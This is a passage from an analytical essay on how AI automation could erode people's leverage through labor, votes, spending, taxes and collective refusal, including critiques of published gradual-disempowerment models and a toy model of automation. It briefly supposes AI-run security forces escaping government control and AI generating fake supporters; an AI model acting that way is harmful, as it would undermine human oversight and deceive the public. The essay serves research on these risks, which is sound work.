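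Bahrain shows how much this matters to rulers. Chenoweth says that Saudi Arabia sent troops there to avoid defections among Bahrain's own forces. The foreign soldiers had fewer ties to the protesters and less reason to hesitate. The protests were large enough to meet the 3.5 percent rule, but the state could use foreign troops in place of the local forces whose refusal might have helped the protesters succeed.

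Whether officers refuse orders depends partly on the protesters. In Chenoweth's account, police are less likely to escalate when a crowd resembles the general population and stays peaceful. Refusal also depends on whether officers can act together. About 31 percent of Americans in protective service jobs, which include police and firefighters, belong to a union, three times the national rate. A police union could support officers who refuse an unlawful order, but it could equally protect those who carry it out.

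A modeler can count the human personnel but has to assume how likely soldiers are to refuse, because no agency publishes that probability. Officers who intend to disobey have reason to hide it, and a poll taken in calm times would not show what they would do in front of a crowd. A soldier's willingness to refuse also depends on how many others already have, since the first to disobey risks a court-martial and the hundredth probably doesn't.

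### Replacement workers

AI could change every part of this capacity. The most direct change for strikes is that an employer may no longer need the strikers. American law already allows employers to hire permanent replacements for strikers in some cases, and an AI system does not have to be recruited or trained on the day of the walkout.

The firm in the earlier example loses 100 a day in a strike until it installs an AI system, and 30 a day afterward. If the union can hold out for 20 days, the strike costs the firm 2,000 without the system, 1,090 if it installs the system after a week, and 600 if the system is already running. A union may therefore lose power even while its membership grows, so membership alone is a poor measure of leverage.

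However, workers can use the power they still have to restrict their replacement. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that limits how studios use AI. In 2025, strike activity was highest in health care, where hospitals still need people at the bedside. In Oregon, 5,000 nurses struck for 46 days and won large raises and better staffing. Governments can also help strikers hold out longer. New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Washington pay them unemployment benefits, which makes strike funds last longer.

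### Surveillance and cheaper organizing

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. In Granovetter's square, detaining one person might be enough. If the police know who has a threshold of 0 and detain that person in the morning, the other 99 go home. The crowd's average willingness to riot has hardly changed, and no one outside would know that a riot had been possible.

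Macy and Evtushenko's results imply that collective refusal is harder for the police to prevent, because in a large population someone unexpected will eventually refuse first. The state would have to watch everyone continuously. AI makes that cheaper, and people who know they are being watched may wait for more people to refuse before they join.

*AI-tocracy* (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study covers only China, which already had a large police force and tight control of the press, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

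Organizing is also getting easier. A small union can use a chatbot to translate leaflets, draft legal letters and answer members' questions at any hour. Software could also solve the problem of going first. Suppose each of the 100 people privately tells an app how many others would have to join before she did, and the app announces a date only when enough people have agreed. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one, the app would announce a date, because everyone's condition is met if all 100 act. Such an app needs little or no AI, but people must trust that the pledges are real, and AI makes it easy to create thousands of fake supporters. A leaked list of pledges would also give an employer or the police the thresholds they want.

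Social media offers the closest precedent. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova's study of the 2011 protests in Russia found that a 10 percent increase in the use of VK, the country's main social network, raised the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seems to have done this by making it easier to coordinate. It didn't spread opposition to the government, and its users were if anything less willing to protest beforehand.

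However, the effect of mobilization has faded considerably since the 2010s, so larger crowds do not guarantee success. Chenoweth also notes that people now get their news from separate algorithmic feeds, which makes it harder for a movement to reach everyone at once the way Solidarity's banned newspaper did in Poland.

### Automated security forces

People have the fewest remedies for losing the remaining part, the capacity to refuse together. Suppose a government needs six of its ten police units to clear a square, and each unit independently has an even chance of refusing. If all ten are human, the order fails 62 percent of the time. If machines that always obey replace three of them, the government needs only three of the seven human units, and the order fails 23 percent of the time. Once machines replace six, the order succeeds even if all four human units refuse. As in the committee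 with AI members, the share of humans falls steadily, but they lose the ability to block a decision at a particular point, here when 40 percent of the units are still human.

The example favors the government by assuming that units decide independently. If one unit's refusal encourages the next, ten human units may all refuse together, and replacing a few of them could do more to stop the cascade than the example implies. The example also assumes that the machines obey. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems would not challenge authority out of personal conviction if governments control them successfully, but that control may fail.

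Machines also need people to maintain and direct them, and those people could refuse. A government that replaces 100,000 police officers with machines might depend on a few thousand technicians. Each technician would have more power to stop an order than any officer had, but such a small group would be easier to select for loyalty, pay well and watch.

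## Published models that track people's power or capacity over time

Few published models specify how people's power changes from one year to the next. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition counts describe a committee at a single moment. In Restrepo's model, the amount of compute determines labor's share, so the share's past values have no separate effect. A handful of other models give people's capacity or power its own equation. The recent ones that include AI have little data behind them, and their conclusions often don't follow from their equations. Two models from political economy are better built but leave AI out.

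### Capacity that can only fall

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo tracks C, an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Each year,

next C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

where D is the share of decisions that the institution makes without human deliberation. If it delegates everything and nobody uses the remaining capacity, C shrinks by 17 percent a year and halves in 3.7 years. Delegation in turn rises as C falls. Sahoo adds a threshold below which institutions would no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild. He reports that C crosses it after about 18 years, or 25 with standard safeguards such as registers where people can challenge decisions, or 38 if the law protects the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems.

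The printed equation has no inflow, so C can never rise. It stays level only if delegation is zero and staff use their capacity every year. At 10 percent delegation, C halves in 86 years and keeps falling. The loss is irreversible from the first year, so the threshold makes no difference. The paper also describes a package of reforms under which capacity recovers. The printed equation can't produce a recovery, so the simulation must include something the paper doesn't print.

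The reported years are hard to check because the paper gives no value for the threshold and no formula for delegation. If the institution delegates everything from the start, its staff stay in practice, and the threshold is a quarter of the original capacity, C crosses the threshold after 17 years. With the slower and faster erosion rates that Sahoo tries, it takes 46 and 9 years. All three figures fall within his reported ranges of 15–20, 40–50 and 8–12 years. If the penalty for disuse also applies every year, no single threshold fits all three ranges, so the 0.09 penalty may have had little effect on the results.

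Sahoo's support for the two rates, 8 and 9 percent, is weak, though they may still be reasonable guesses. He cites a 10 to 15 percent monthly loss in people's accuracy at correcting AI, then treats it as an annual rate of 0.10 to 0.15. A loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year. He cites a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" as support for the decay of unused skills. He also takes a figure for the privatization of British prisons from a book published in 1989, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

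His historical test uses the US federal budget. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. The paper describes this as a drop from 86 to 52 percent of federal spending. Those figures imply a total of about $175 billion in both years, but the federal government spends trillions, so the percentages presumably refer to prevention and emergency spending combined. The test also can't show whether 0.08 is the right rate, because no government had delegated decisions to AGI in those years.

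Adding an inflow of newly trained people to the model would change the outcome. If a government trains enough people each year to restore 5 percent of the original capacity, C levels off at 0.05 / 0.17, or 29 percent, even with full delegation and constant disuse. It never falls to the 25 percent threshold. Sahoo argues, without modeling it, that institutions will stop paying for such training because people who can judge AI decisions cost more than the AI. The argument is serious, but testing it would require adding an equation for the training budget.

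### Skill that depends on practice

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do include an inflow. They track people's skill H and the share of tasks they delegate D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Practice builds skill at rate α, but only on the tasks people still do themselves, and faster when they already know something. Disuse erodes it at rate β. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn from nothing. With D held fixed and ε ignored, skill settles at

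H = 1 − (β/α) × D / (1 − D)

If β/α is 0.5, people who delegate half their tasks end up with a skill of 0.5, and people who delegate two thirds end up with none. With ε included, the second group ends up with about 0.1 instead.

The cliff comes from the assumption that learning requires existing skill. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, drop it. In their equation,

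dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

u is the share of thinking that people hand to AI and r is outside support such as education. People learn at the same speed whatever they already know. The table shows where capacity ends up under each equation if delegation never changes. It sets β/α and a/b to 0.5 and leaves out ε and r.

| Share of work delegated | No inflow | Learning needs existing skill | Learning needs no existing skill |
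|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The 2.00 appears because nothing in the last equation caps human ability. Wu and colleagues also report a critical level of AI dependence at which the system changes regime. But when u is fixed, their equations are linear and have one resting point, which is stable for every u above zero. Their critical level is only the steepest part of a smooth curve. They say they don't intend the model as a quantitatively validated account of society.

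Delegation in Park and colleagues' model follows a second equation:

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the AI's ability relative to human experts. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). Delegation lowers their skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate more. As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable end states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with full delegation and no skill.

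In simulations of 100 people, skill drops sharply when AI capability, K, is around 0.85. The paper calls this the enrichment paradox because a better tool leaves people less capable. Average skill ends at 0.59 when K is 0.85 and at 0.16 when K is 0.90. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises average skill at K = 0.90 to 0.31, still far below the starting level of 0.8. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023 on the paper's measure of K, an average of scores on four professional and academic tests. Park and colleagues caution that such tests may overstate what AI can do at work.

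They also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation gives a different answer. With their baseline rates (α of 0.05 and β of 0.03), full delegation reduces skill from 0.8 to 0.01 in 146 time steps. If the AI then disappears, practice restores skill to 0.8 in 105 steps. Elsewhere they estimate that going from zero to 0.5 would take about 2,000 steps, but the equation gives 92 because learning speeds up as skill returns. In this model, the loss lasts because people keep delegating while the AI works.

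### Fitting the model to test scores

Park and colleagues derive a forgetting rate, β, from each of four published findings. In one, doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks became 21 percent worse at detecting precancerous growths without it, which gives β = 0.02 a week. In another, students who practiced with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on a later exam than students who had no AI, but they may have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten anything. Park and colleagues acknowledge that each rate fits its single observation exactly, so the fit doesn't test the model.

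The larger test uses PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. The researchers fitted the skill equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using each country's share of people on the internet as D. The three-parameter model explains 94.6 percent of the variation and scores better than simpler curves on a measure that penalizes extra parameters.

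This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because countries' scores differ far more from each other than they change over twenty years, so any model that starts each country near its own first score will explain most of the variation. Internet access is also a poor proxy for delegating mathematics. The fitted rates (α of 0.013 and β of 0.004) imply that skill eventually falls to almost nothing wherever D stays above 76 percent. Sweden reached 97 percent, so if D stayed there, its students would lose nearly all their mathematical skill. The predicted fall is slow, about two points a year at first, and with only two decades of scores we can't distinguish it from a mild decline that soon stops.

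Park and colleagues concede that curriculum reforms, demographic changes and COVID-19 may also have lowered scores, and that observational data can't establish the cause. They say current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

### Human and machine ability on one scale

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) measures human ability in points on the IQ scale, which psychologists already use. It separates reasoning in unfamiliar situations from accumulated knowledge, and each supports the other. Without AI, a typical adult in the model settles at 87.7 for reasoning and 104.5 for knowledge. AI strengthens or weakens the links between the two by an amount that depends on the ratio of machine to human ability.

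The model's weak point is its ratio of machine to human ability. Jolakoski and colleagues set it at 0.54, which gives AI 8 percent of its maximum effect, and they acknowledge that the ratio assumes human and machine ability can be measured on one scale. The figure for machine ability is an average of the AI's scores on a test of ten abilities, including 0 and 4 out of 10 on the two long-term memory abilities. Leaving out those two scores raises the ratio to 0.72 and the effect to 21 percent, so the result depends on which abilities are counted.

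This model leaves the direction of AI's effect more open than the others do. In one case, AI directly weakens reasoning but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If it is more than 1.9 times as large, both improve. In between, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. Jolakoski and colleagues try different values for these effects but don't estimate them from data, so the model doesn't predict which outcome to expect. It also describes one typical person between the ages of 20 and 60, so it leaves out how a population replaces its members and educates the newcomers.

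People's skills determine how quickly they could take back work or decisions from AI, and how credible it is that they would, but even a well-measured skill would not itself be leverage.

### Employment and the labor share

In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin published a model in which workers' bargaining power rises and falls in a cycle. It tracks the employment rate and labor's share of output. Workers spend all their wages, and owners invest all their profits:

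growth of the employment rate = (1 − labor share) / k − (g + n)

growth of the labor share = wage growth − g

Here k is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, g is productivity growth and n is workforce growth. Wages grow faster when more people have jobs.

Suppose k is 4, productivity grows by 2 percent a year and the workforce by 1 percent, and wages grow by the employment rate minus 93 percent. The two variables then circle around an employment rate of 95 percent and a labor share of 88 percent. The share is unrealistically high because the model's owners consume nothing. When employment reaches 97 percent, wages grow by 4 percent, faster than productivity, so the labor share rises. That reduces profits and investment, and jobs become scarce. Wage growth then falls behind productivity until profits recover and firms hire again. Labor's share has inertia in this model because each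 year's wage starts from last year's, which makes the wage rate a stock.

Workers' losses always reverse in this model, which makes it a useful contrast with the models of decline. The reversal depends on slow productivity growth, though. If AI raised g to 10 percent, wages could grow by at most 7 percent even with everyone employed, and the labor share would shrink by at least 3 percent a year indefinitely. Employment would drop until the share fell below 56 percent, then recover. The economy would end up with full employment, rising wages and a labor share close to zero, as in Restrepo's model. (Goodwin's equations let employment exceed 100 percent, so a modeler has to add the cap.)

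The two models differ on what a strike could do at that point. In Goodwin's model, machines need workers in fixed proportion, so if everyone walked out, production would stop however small the labor share had become. Workers would therefore be totally disempowered as measured by the labor share, but not at all as measured by what a strike could do. The fixed proportions also rule out AI that can replace workers.

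### The state and civil society

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) model people's power separately from the state's. Society's capacity is its ability to organize and act collectively. State capacity, which an elite controls, includes the ability to collect taxes and enforce decisions. Both are stocks between 0 and 1 that rise with investment and fall with depreciation.

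The two sides fight over the country's income. The elite wins if the state's capacity exceeds society's by more than a random amount that represents luck. Both sides gain most from adding capacity when they are evenly matched, because a small addition can then decide the outcome. Neither gains much when one is far ahead. Building capacity also takes more resources for a side that has very little.

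Suppose, in a simplified version, that each side adds 0.10 × (1 − gap) to its capacity each year, where the gap is the difference between the two sides' capacities, and loses 0.05. A side with capacity below 0.2 adds 0.02 less. If society starts at 0.4 and the state at 0.5, each gains 0.04 in the first year and both eventually reach 1. Acemoglu and Robinson call this outcome an inclusive state.

If AI raises the state's capacity overnight by 0.3, to 0.8, the increase does no lasting harm, since both sides still invest more than they lose and both still reach 1. An increase of 0.5 widens the gap to 0.6. Society's capacity runs out after about 26 years, and the state's drifts down to 0.5 because it no longer faces a rival. The result is a despotic state that is less capable than the inclusive state would have become. If society starts far ahead instead, the state withers. Acemoglu and Robinson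 illustrate the three outcomes with Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro, which shared some early institutions or social structures but ended up very differently. The cases show that the theory is plausible, but they aren't used to estimate any of its parameters.

The 0-to-1 scale is more meaningful here than in most models of influence, because the gap between the two sides determines each side's chance of winning. Researchers could in principle estimate this gap from how often popular movements succeed. By that measure, the declining success rate of nonviolent campaigns would suggest that states have gained an advantage.

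In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), language models score countries on the two axes using written descriptions, such as "dominant" for a society that scores 9 or 10. The scores are closer to a ranking than to a measurement. The material on Britain around 1830 also includes Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the period was one of balanced growth, so a score that agrees with them is weak evidence for the theory.

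The basic version of the state-society model also leaves out the elite's economic dependence on people, which matters most in gradual disempowerment. It fixes the country's income at 1 whatever the two capacities are, so an elite that crushes society loses no income from workers, customers or taxpayers. An extension lets both capacities raise income. To represent AI, a modeler could reduce society's contribution to income over time, or make state capacity easier to build.

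In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to AGI without equations. They warn that AGI could give the state such powers of surveillance and control that it becomes despotic, or strengthen other actors so much that the state loses its legitimacy and its ability to govern. In a model that tracked only people's power relative to the state, the second outcome would appear as a gain for people. But if those other actors are AI companies, ordinary people may lose power to them as the state weakens, which a model containing only people and the state cannot represent.

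### Where the models start

Most of this work is open to the objection that it assumes people start from a healthy position. Kulveit and colleagues claim at the outset that today's societal systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences, though they don't claim that the systems are just. Critics reply that people's power or capacity may have begun to decline before AI. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, according to the international PIAAC survey. Gilens and Page's disputed findings about whose opinions shape American policy also support this view.

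The effect of the starting level depends on the model's equations. In Sahoo's model, an institution that starts at 60 percent of full capacity falls below a threshold of 25 percent after 11 years of full delegation, compared with 17 years if it starts at full capacity. Capacity ends at zero in both cases. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the starting level makes no difference in the long run. In Goodwin's model, it sets the size of a cycle that continues indefinitely.

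In the model of Park and colleagues, the starting level of skill can determine whether people keep their skills. Their simulations start at 0.8, but fitting the model to PISA scores gives 0.64 for the average student in 2003. If K is 0.7, people initially delegate a tenth of their tasks, and the other settings keep their baseline values, a population that starts at 0.8 stops delegating and approaches full skill. With the same settings, a population that starts at 0.64 learns for a while, but its delegation grows faster than its skill, and it ends up fully dependent on the AI.

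The starting point also determines the outcome in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but there the balance between society's power and the state's matters as well as the level. In the simplified version, a society that starts at 0.3 against a state at 0.3 ends up inclusive, while a society that starts at 0.4 against a state at 1 loses all its power. Evidence that people's abilities have declined therefore isn't enough to place a country in the model, because the state's capacity may have declined too.

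## One model run with each definition, and with combinations

The published models differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of a result comes from the definition of leverage. A smaller model can isolate that effect by changing only the definition.

### The model

Let a be the share of today's human work that AI has taken over. It changes at the rate

da/dt = r(1 − a) − kL

The term r(1 − a) is adoption, in which firms each year automate a fixed fraction of the work that people still do. The term kL is a brake that people can apply, for example through strikes or laws, where L is their leverage, scaled to 1 at the start. If a starts at 0, with r = 0.10 and k = 0.06 a year, the brake cuts the initial speed of automation from 10 percentage points a year to 4. If the brake is stronger than adoption, a falls and people get some work back.

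These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Graham (2011), in *Varieties of System Dynamics Practice*, quotes Forrester's advice that parameter values are the least important aspect of a model, because its behavior is relatively insensitive to many of them. The form of an equation can matter more. Kleemann, Dianati and Pedercini, in *Elasticity formulations*, note that the choice of formula for a nonlinear relationship can significantly affect a model's accuracy, and the link between automation and leverage is nonlinear.

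Starting every definition at L = 1 with the same k implicitly assumes that a full set of votes slows automation exactly as much as full dependence on labor does. Nobody has measured either effect, so the comparison can show how the shape of each definition affects the results, but it can't show which kind of leverage is stronger today.

Automation stops when adoption equals the brake, which happens when

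L = (r/k)(1 − a) = 1.67 × (1 − a)

The outcome therefore depends on how fast leverage disappears compared with the work that people still do.

### Results for the five definitions

| Definition | L | Automated after 10 years | Time until half automated | End state | L at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1 − a | 33% | 17 years | 100% | 0 |
| Votes | 1 | 25% | Never | 40% | 1 |
| Consumer demand | 1 − 0.5a | 29% | 30 years | 57% | 0.71 |
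| Tax base | (1 − a) / (1 − 0.5a) | 29% | 24 years | 80% | 0.33 |
| Refusal | 1 while a is below 0.6, then 0 | 25% | Never without a shock | 40%, or 100% after a shock past 60% | 1 or 0 |

The five forecasts end up 60 points apart, but after a decade they are still within 8 points of each other, so ten years of data would barely distinguish them.

**Labor.** Putting L = 1 − a into the equation gives da/dt = (0.10 − 0.06)(1 − a), so AI automates 4 percent of the remaining human work each year. The solution is a = 1 − e^(−0.04t), which reaches one half after ln 2 / 0.04, or about 17 years. Human leverage shrinks in proportion to the work left to automate, so it delays automation but never stops it.

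This definition measures leverage by the share of work that people do, and withdrawal loss can give a different answer. If every remaining human job is essential, a complete walkout still stops all output when people do only 5 percent of the work. L then stays at 1 until the last job is automated, and automation stops at 40 percent, as it does with votes. If the modeler instead uses the loss from a walkout by half the workforce, scaled to start at 1, automation again runs to completion, but more slowly.

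**Votes.** If everyone keeps the vote and votes keep their effect, L is always 1 and da/dt = 0.04 − 0.10a. Adoption slows as firms run out of easy work to automate, while the brake stays at full strength, and the two are equal at a = 0.4. This forecast depends on the assumption that a vote is as effective in year 40 as in year 1. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a future where that assumption fails and L should be near 0, although everyone can still vote.

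**Consumer demand.** Suppose households lose income in proportion to the work that AI takes over, and get back a fraction τ of it as transfers or dividends. Then L = 1 − (1 − τ)a, and automation stops at

a = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06τ)

With τ = 0.5, automation reaches 57 percent. If households get nothing back, the demand definition becomes the labor definition and automation is complete. If they get everything back, it becomes the votes definition. Even a small τ prevents full automation, although at τ = 0.1 automation still reaches 87 percent. This treatment of demand is generous because it counts spending out of transfers as leverage.

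**Tax base.** Here L is the human share of tax revenue, and θ is the tax rate on AI relative to the rate on labor:

L = (1 − a) / (1 − a + θa)

The stopping condition becomes 1 − (1 − θ)a = 0.6, so a = 0.4 / (1 − θ). At θ = 0.5, automation stops at 80 percent, when people do a fifth of the work but supply a third of the revenue. At θ = 0.6, the formula gives 100 percent, and above that the brake is always too weak to stop automation. If the state taxes AI and labor equally, the result is the same as for labor.

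The tax and demand definitions lead to opposite policy advice. Suppose a government raises its tax on AI to pay larger transfers, which moves both θ and τ from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the demand definition, people gain leverage, and automation stops at 45 percent instead of 77. Under the tax definition, they lose leverage, and automation runs to completion instead of stopping at 50 percent. A modeler who used only one definition would recommend the tax or warn against it without noticing that the recommendation depended on the definition.

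**Refusal.** The rule that L drops from 1 to 0 at a = 0.6 crudely represents the tipping points in strikes and police refusals. Without a shock, automation rises to 40 percent and stops, and the graph is identical to the one for votes. The two definitions give different results only after a shock, such as a recession in which firms replace many workers at once. If the shock takes a from 0.40 to 0.55, people still have full leverage and push automation back toward 40 percent, halving the excess every seven years. If it takes a to 0.65, they have no leverage, and automation is 90 percent complete about 13 years later.

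It is doubtful that automation can reverse. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI system costs less than a worker, after adjusting for risk, a cost-minimizing firm will not go back to that worker as long as human costs and organizational constraints stay the same and switching costs are negligible. New regulation, better-trained workers or greater risks from AI could change that. If automation never reverses, the end states in the table stay the same, because *a* only rises toward them, but the effects of shocks would add up. Two 15-point shocks 20 years apart take *a* from 0.40 to 0.70 without reversal, but leave it below 0.6 in the reversible version.

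### Changing the strength of the brake

Forrester's advice holds only partly here. The end states depend on the ratio of k to r, so halving the brake has the same effect on them as doubling the speed of adoption.

| Definition | k = 0.03 | k = 0.06 | k = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tax base (θ = 0.5) | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Consumer demand (τ = 0.5) | 82% | 57% | 18% |
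| Votes | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Refusal | 100% | 40% | 10% |

Defining leverage as labor leads to complete automation in every column, while defining it as votes never does. The results for the tax base and refusal depend heavily on the numbers. With refusal, a weak brake lets automation pass 60 percent without any shock, and people then lose the brake altogether. If k were larger than r, automation would not start under any definition, because leverage would be strong enough to block it on the first day.

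### Giving labor leverage a memory

So far L has been an auxiliary variable that changes the moment a does. In practice, workers may keep some influence for a while after firms stop needing them, because they still have unions and contracts, and employers who are used to consulting them. To represent this, let L be a stock that moves toward 1 − a with a delay of 10 years:

dL/dt = (1 − a − L) / 10

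Automation still runs to completion, because L and a both stop changing only when L = 0 and a = 1. But it now takes about 26 years instead of 17 to reach the halfway point, when people do half the work and have a leverage of 0.64.

The delay matters more after a shock. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of work almost overnight. With no delay, leverage drops to 0.1 and automation keeps rising. With the delay, people still have a leverage of 1 although they do only 10 percent of the work, so the brake is far stronger than adoption. Automation falls to about 71 percent over the next 12 years, then starts rising again as the remembered leverage fades. The population has about a decade in which it could turn its influence into something more lasting, such as a constitutional right, before automation resumes its rise.

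### Rules for combining labor and votes

Most people have several kinds of leverage at once. For labor (1 − a) and votes (1), the rule for combining them determines the outcome completely:

| Rule | Combined L | End state |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two | 1 − a | 100% |
| Their product | 1 − a | 100% |
| Half product, half average | 1 − 0.75a | 73% |
| Their average | 1 − 0.5a | 57% |
| The larger of the two | 1 | 40% |
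| Their sum | 2 − a | 0% |

Taking the smaller of the two treats each kind of leverage as necessary. That would be right if a vote worked only when the winners could call a general strike to enforce it. The product also treats both as necessary, but even a partial loss of one kind weakens the effect of the other. Taking the larger assumes that either kind alone is enough to slow automation. The average lets a surplus of one kind make up for a shortage of the other, and with equal weights it gives the same equation as consumer demand with half of lost income returned. The sum treats them as separate brakes that people can apply together. This doubles the initial braking force, so automation never begins.

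Researchers who measure democracy have faced the same choice. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project scores countries on five components of electoral democracy, including voting rights and freedom of association. Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data* explains that half of the index is the product of the five components and half is their weighted average. V-Dem combines them this way because they partly compensate for each other and partly reinforce each other. Voting rights can make up to some extent for a lack of the right to protest, but they also matter more if people can vote for an opposition. With equal weights on labor and votes, the same formula stops automation at 73 percent. Our World in Data still considers the aggregation somewhat arbitrary, and any fixed mixture here would be too.

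Multiplying all five definitions together counts the loss of work several times, because the formulas for demand and the tax base already contain 1 − a. Under the smaller-of rule, labor determines how fast automation grows until it reaches 60 percent, when refusal fails and leverage no longer slows automation. Automation reaches 90 percent after 37 years, compared with 58 for labor alone. Under the larger-of rule, automation again settles at 40 percent. Under the average, it settles at 54 percent, but after a shock past 60 percent it settles at 72. Refusal therefore still has a tipping point, but the other kinds of leverage limit how far automation rises after it.

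### Whether the other four rest on labor

The choice between these rules depends on whether votes, spending, taxes and refusal all get their force from the need for human work. If they do, they fail when that need disappears, and the smaller-of rule is the better approximation. If they have force of their own, averages and maximums are more reasonable.

*Is democracy a fad* makes the clearest case for labor as the foundation, building on Acemoglu and Robinson's economic theory of democracy. In farming societies the rich owned land, which the poor could easily divide among themselves if they came to power. Industrial wealth is harder to seize without destroying it, and factory owners also gain from publicly funded schools. Refusing reform also became riskier, because workers lived close together in cities, armies recruited ordinary people in large numbers, and a stoppage could spread through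 long supply chains. Automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines could suppress protests. The rich would also have more to fear from elections, since most voters would live on welfare payments and could demand redistribution without harming production. The essay acknowledges that many historical cases don't fit the theory.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) extends the argument to the institutions that people usually expect to protect democracy, such as parties, courts and civil society. How these institutions work depends on who holds economic and coercive power, so they may not work in an automated economy as they did in an industrial one.

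Retired people are the obvious counterexample, because their votes evidently can protect them even though nobody needs their labor. They make up much of the electorate in rich countries, do little paid work and live mainly on pensions and assets. Vlandas (2023) argues in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* that they still have great political influence, because they are numerous and more likely to vote than younger people. Governments with aging electorates spend more on pensions and less on education and family policy, and they still risk losing votes if they cut public pensions.

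The example is weaker than it looks, though, because retired people vote in countries that still depend on everyone else's work, and their pensions come largely from taxes on workers. A government that abolished elections to save money on pensions would also have to contend with workers. No country has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people in pensioners' position. Vlandas's evidence also raises doubt about whether voters would use the brake. Older voters punish governments for inflation and pension cuts but are relatively indifferent to unemployment and low growth. If most voters lived on transfers, they might keep full power to slow automation but use their votes to defend their payments instead.

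Norway shows that people's leverage as voters can outlast their leverage as a tax base. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how the country used state institutions to bring its oil wealth under political control. But Norway still needed its people as workers, so the case doesn't show whether votes can outlast leverage from labor.

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review, suggests that the connections are more complicated than either side implies. It finds three main reasons why rulers shared power: economic development that reduced inequality, the need for willing soldiers, and the rising value of educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when states were asking people to fight and pay. But the review finds that fear of revolt is unlikely to have been a main cause, partly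 because heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. This is evidence against treating refusal as the main support for votes, although gun ownership is a poor measure of people's ability to organize.

Military service is human work, but AI could automate it on a different schedule from office work. A state might replace most of its soldiers with drones while still needing nurses and electricians, or the reverse. Von Knebel also notes that democracies processed information better than central planners could, an advantage that has little to do with citizens' labor. AI may reduce that advantage by letting autocracies analyze vast amounts of data. So AI could weaken several supports of the vote at the same time by acting on each one separately, even if none of them rests on labor. Laws that preserve human jobs would protect the vote if labor is its foundation, but they would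 leave the other supports exposed if AI weakens each one separately.

The evidence best supports partial dependence with a long delay. Votes have kept working for groups and countries that lost one form of economic leverage, but never for a whole population that had lost all of them. The model can represent this with the same stock as before. If votes lose their effect as human work disappears, but with a delay of 50 years instead of 10, automation still runs to completion and reaches the halfway point after about 46 years. After 20 years it is at 37 percent, compared with 35 percent if votes never weaken, so for the first two decades a society whose votes depend on labor would look almost the same as one whose votes don't. After 40 years the figures are 48 and 39 percent.

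### Feedbacks and differences the model leaves out

The adoption rate r is constant, although falling wages could slow it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on competing firms that automate, displaced workers push wages down toward the cost of AI until replacing the remaining workers saves nothing. If r fell in proportion to the share of work automated, automation would stop at 40 percent even under the labor definition. The remaining workers would keep their jobs because their wages had fallen to the cost of AI, so a low value of a is poor evidence that people have leverage.

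The brake could also grow stronger. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) points out that inequality caused by automation can lead to political instability, which limits further automation. If k rose linearly from 0.06 at the start to 0.12 at full automation, automation would stop at 67 percent under the labor definition instead of running to completion. Omitted feedbacks like these can change the outcome as much as the definition of leverage does, so a modeler should test both.

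Ownership works in the other direction. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation concentrates wealth further and faster, which shortens the period in which governments can intervene cheaply, and foreign ownership drains the tax base. The toy model keeps τ at 0.5 however much AI income goes abroad. Under the demand definition, automation would become complete rather than stop at 57 percent if τ shrank from 0.5 to zero as it advanced.

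The model also has only one population and one country, so it cannot show five technicians gaining leverage as 95 of their coworkers lose it, owners applying the brake for their own purposes, or competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep human influence, the most powerful economies may end up having the most disempowered populations. A strong brake in one country could then reduce that country's global influence while automation continued elsewhere, and voters who saw this might release the brake.
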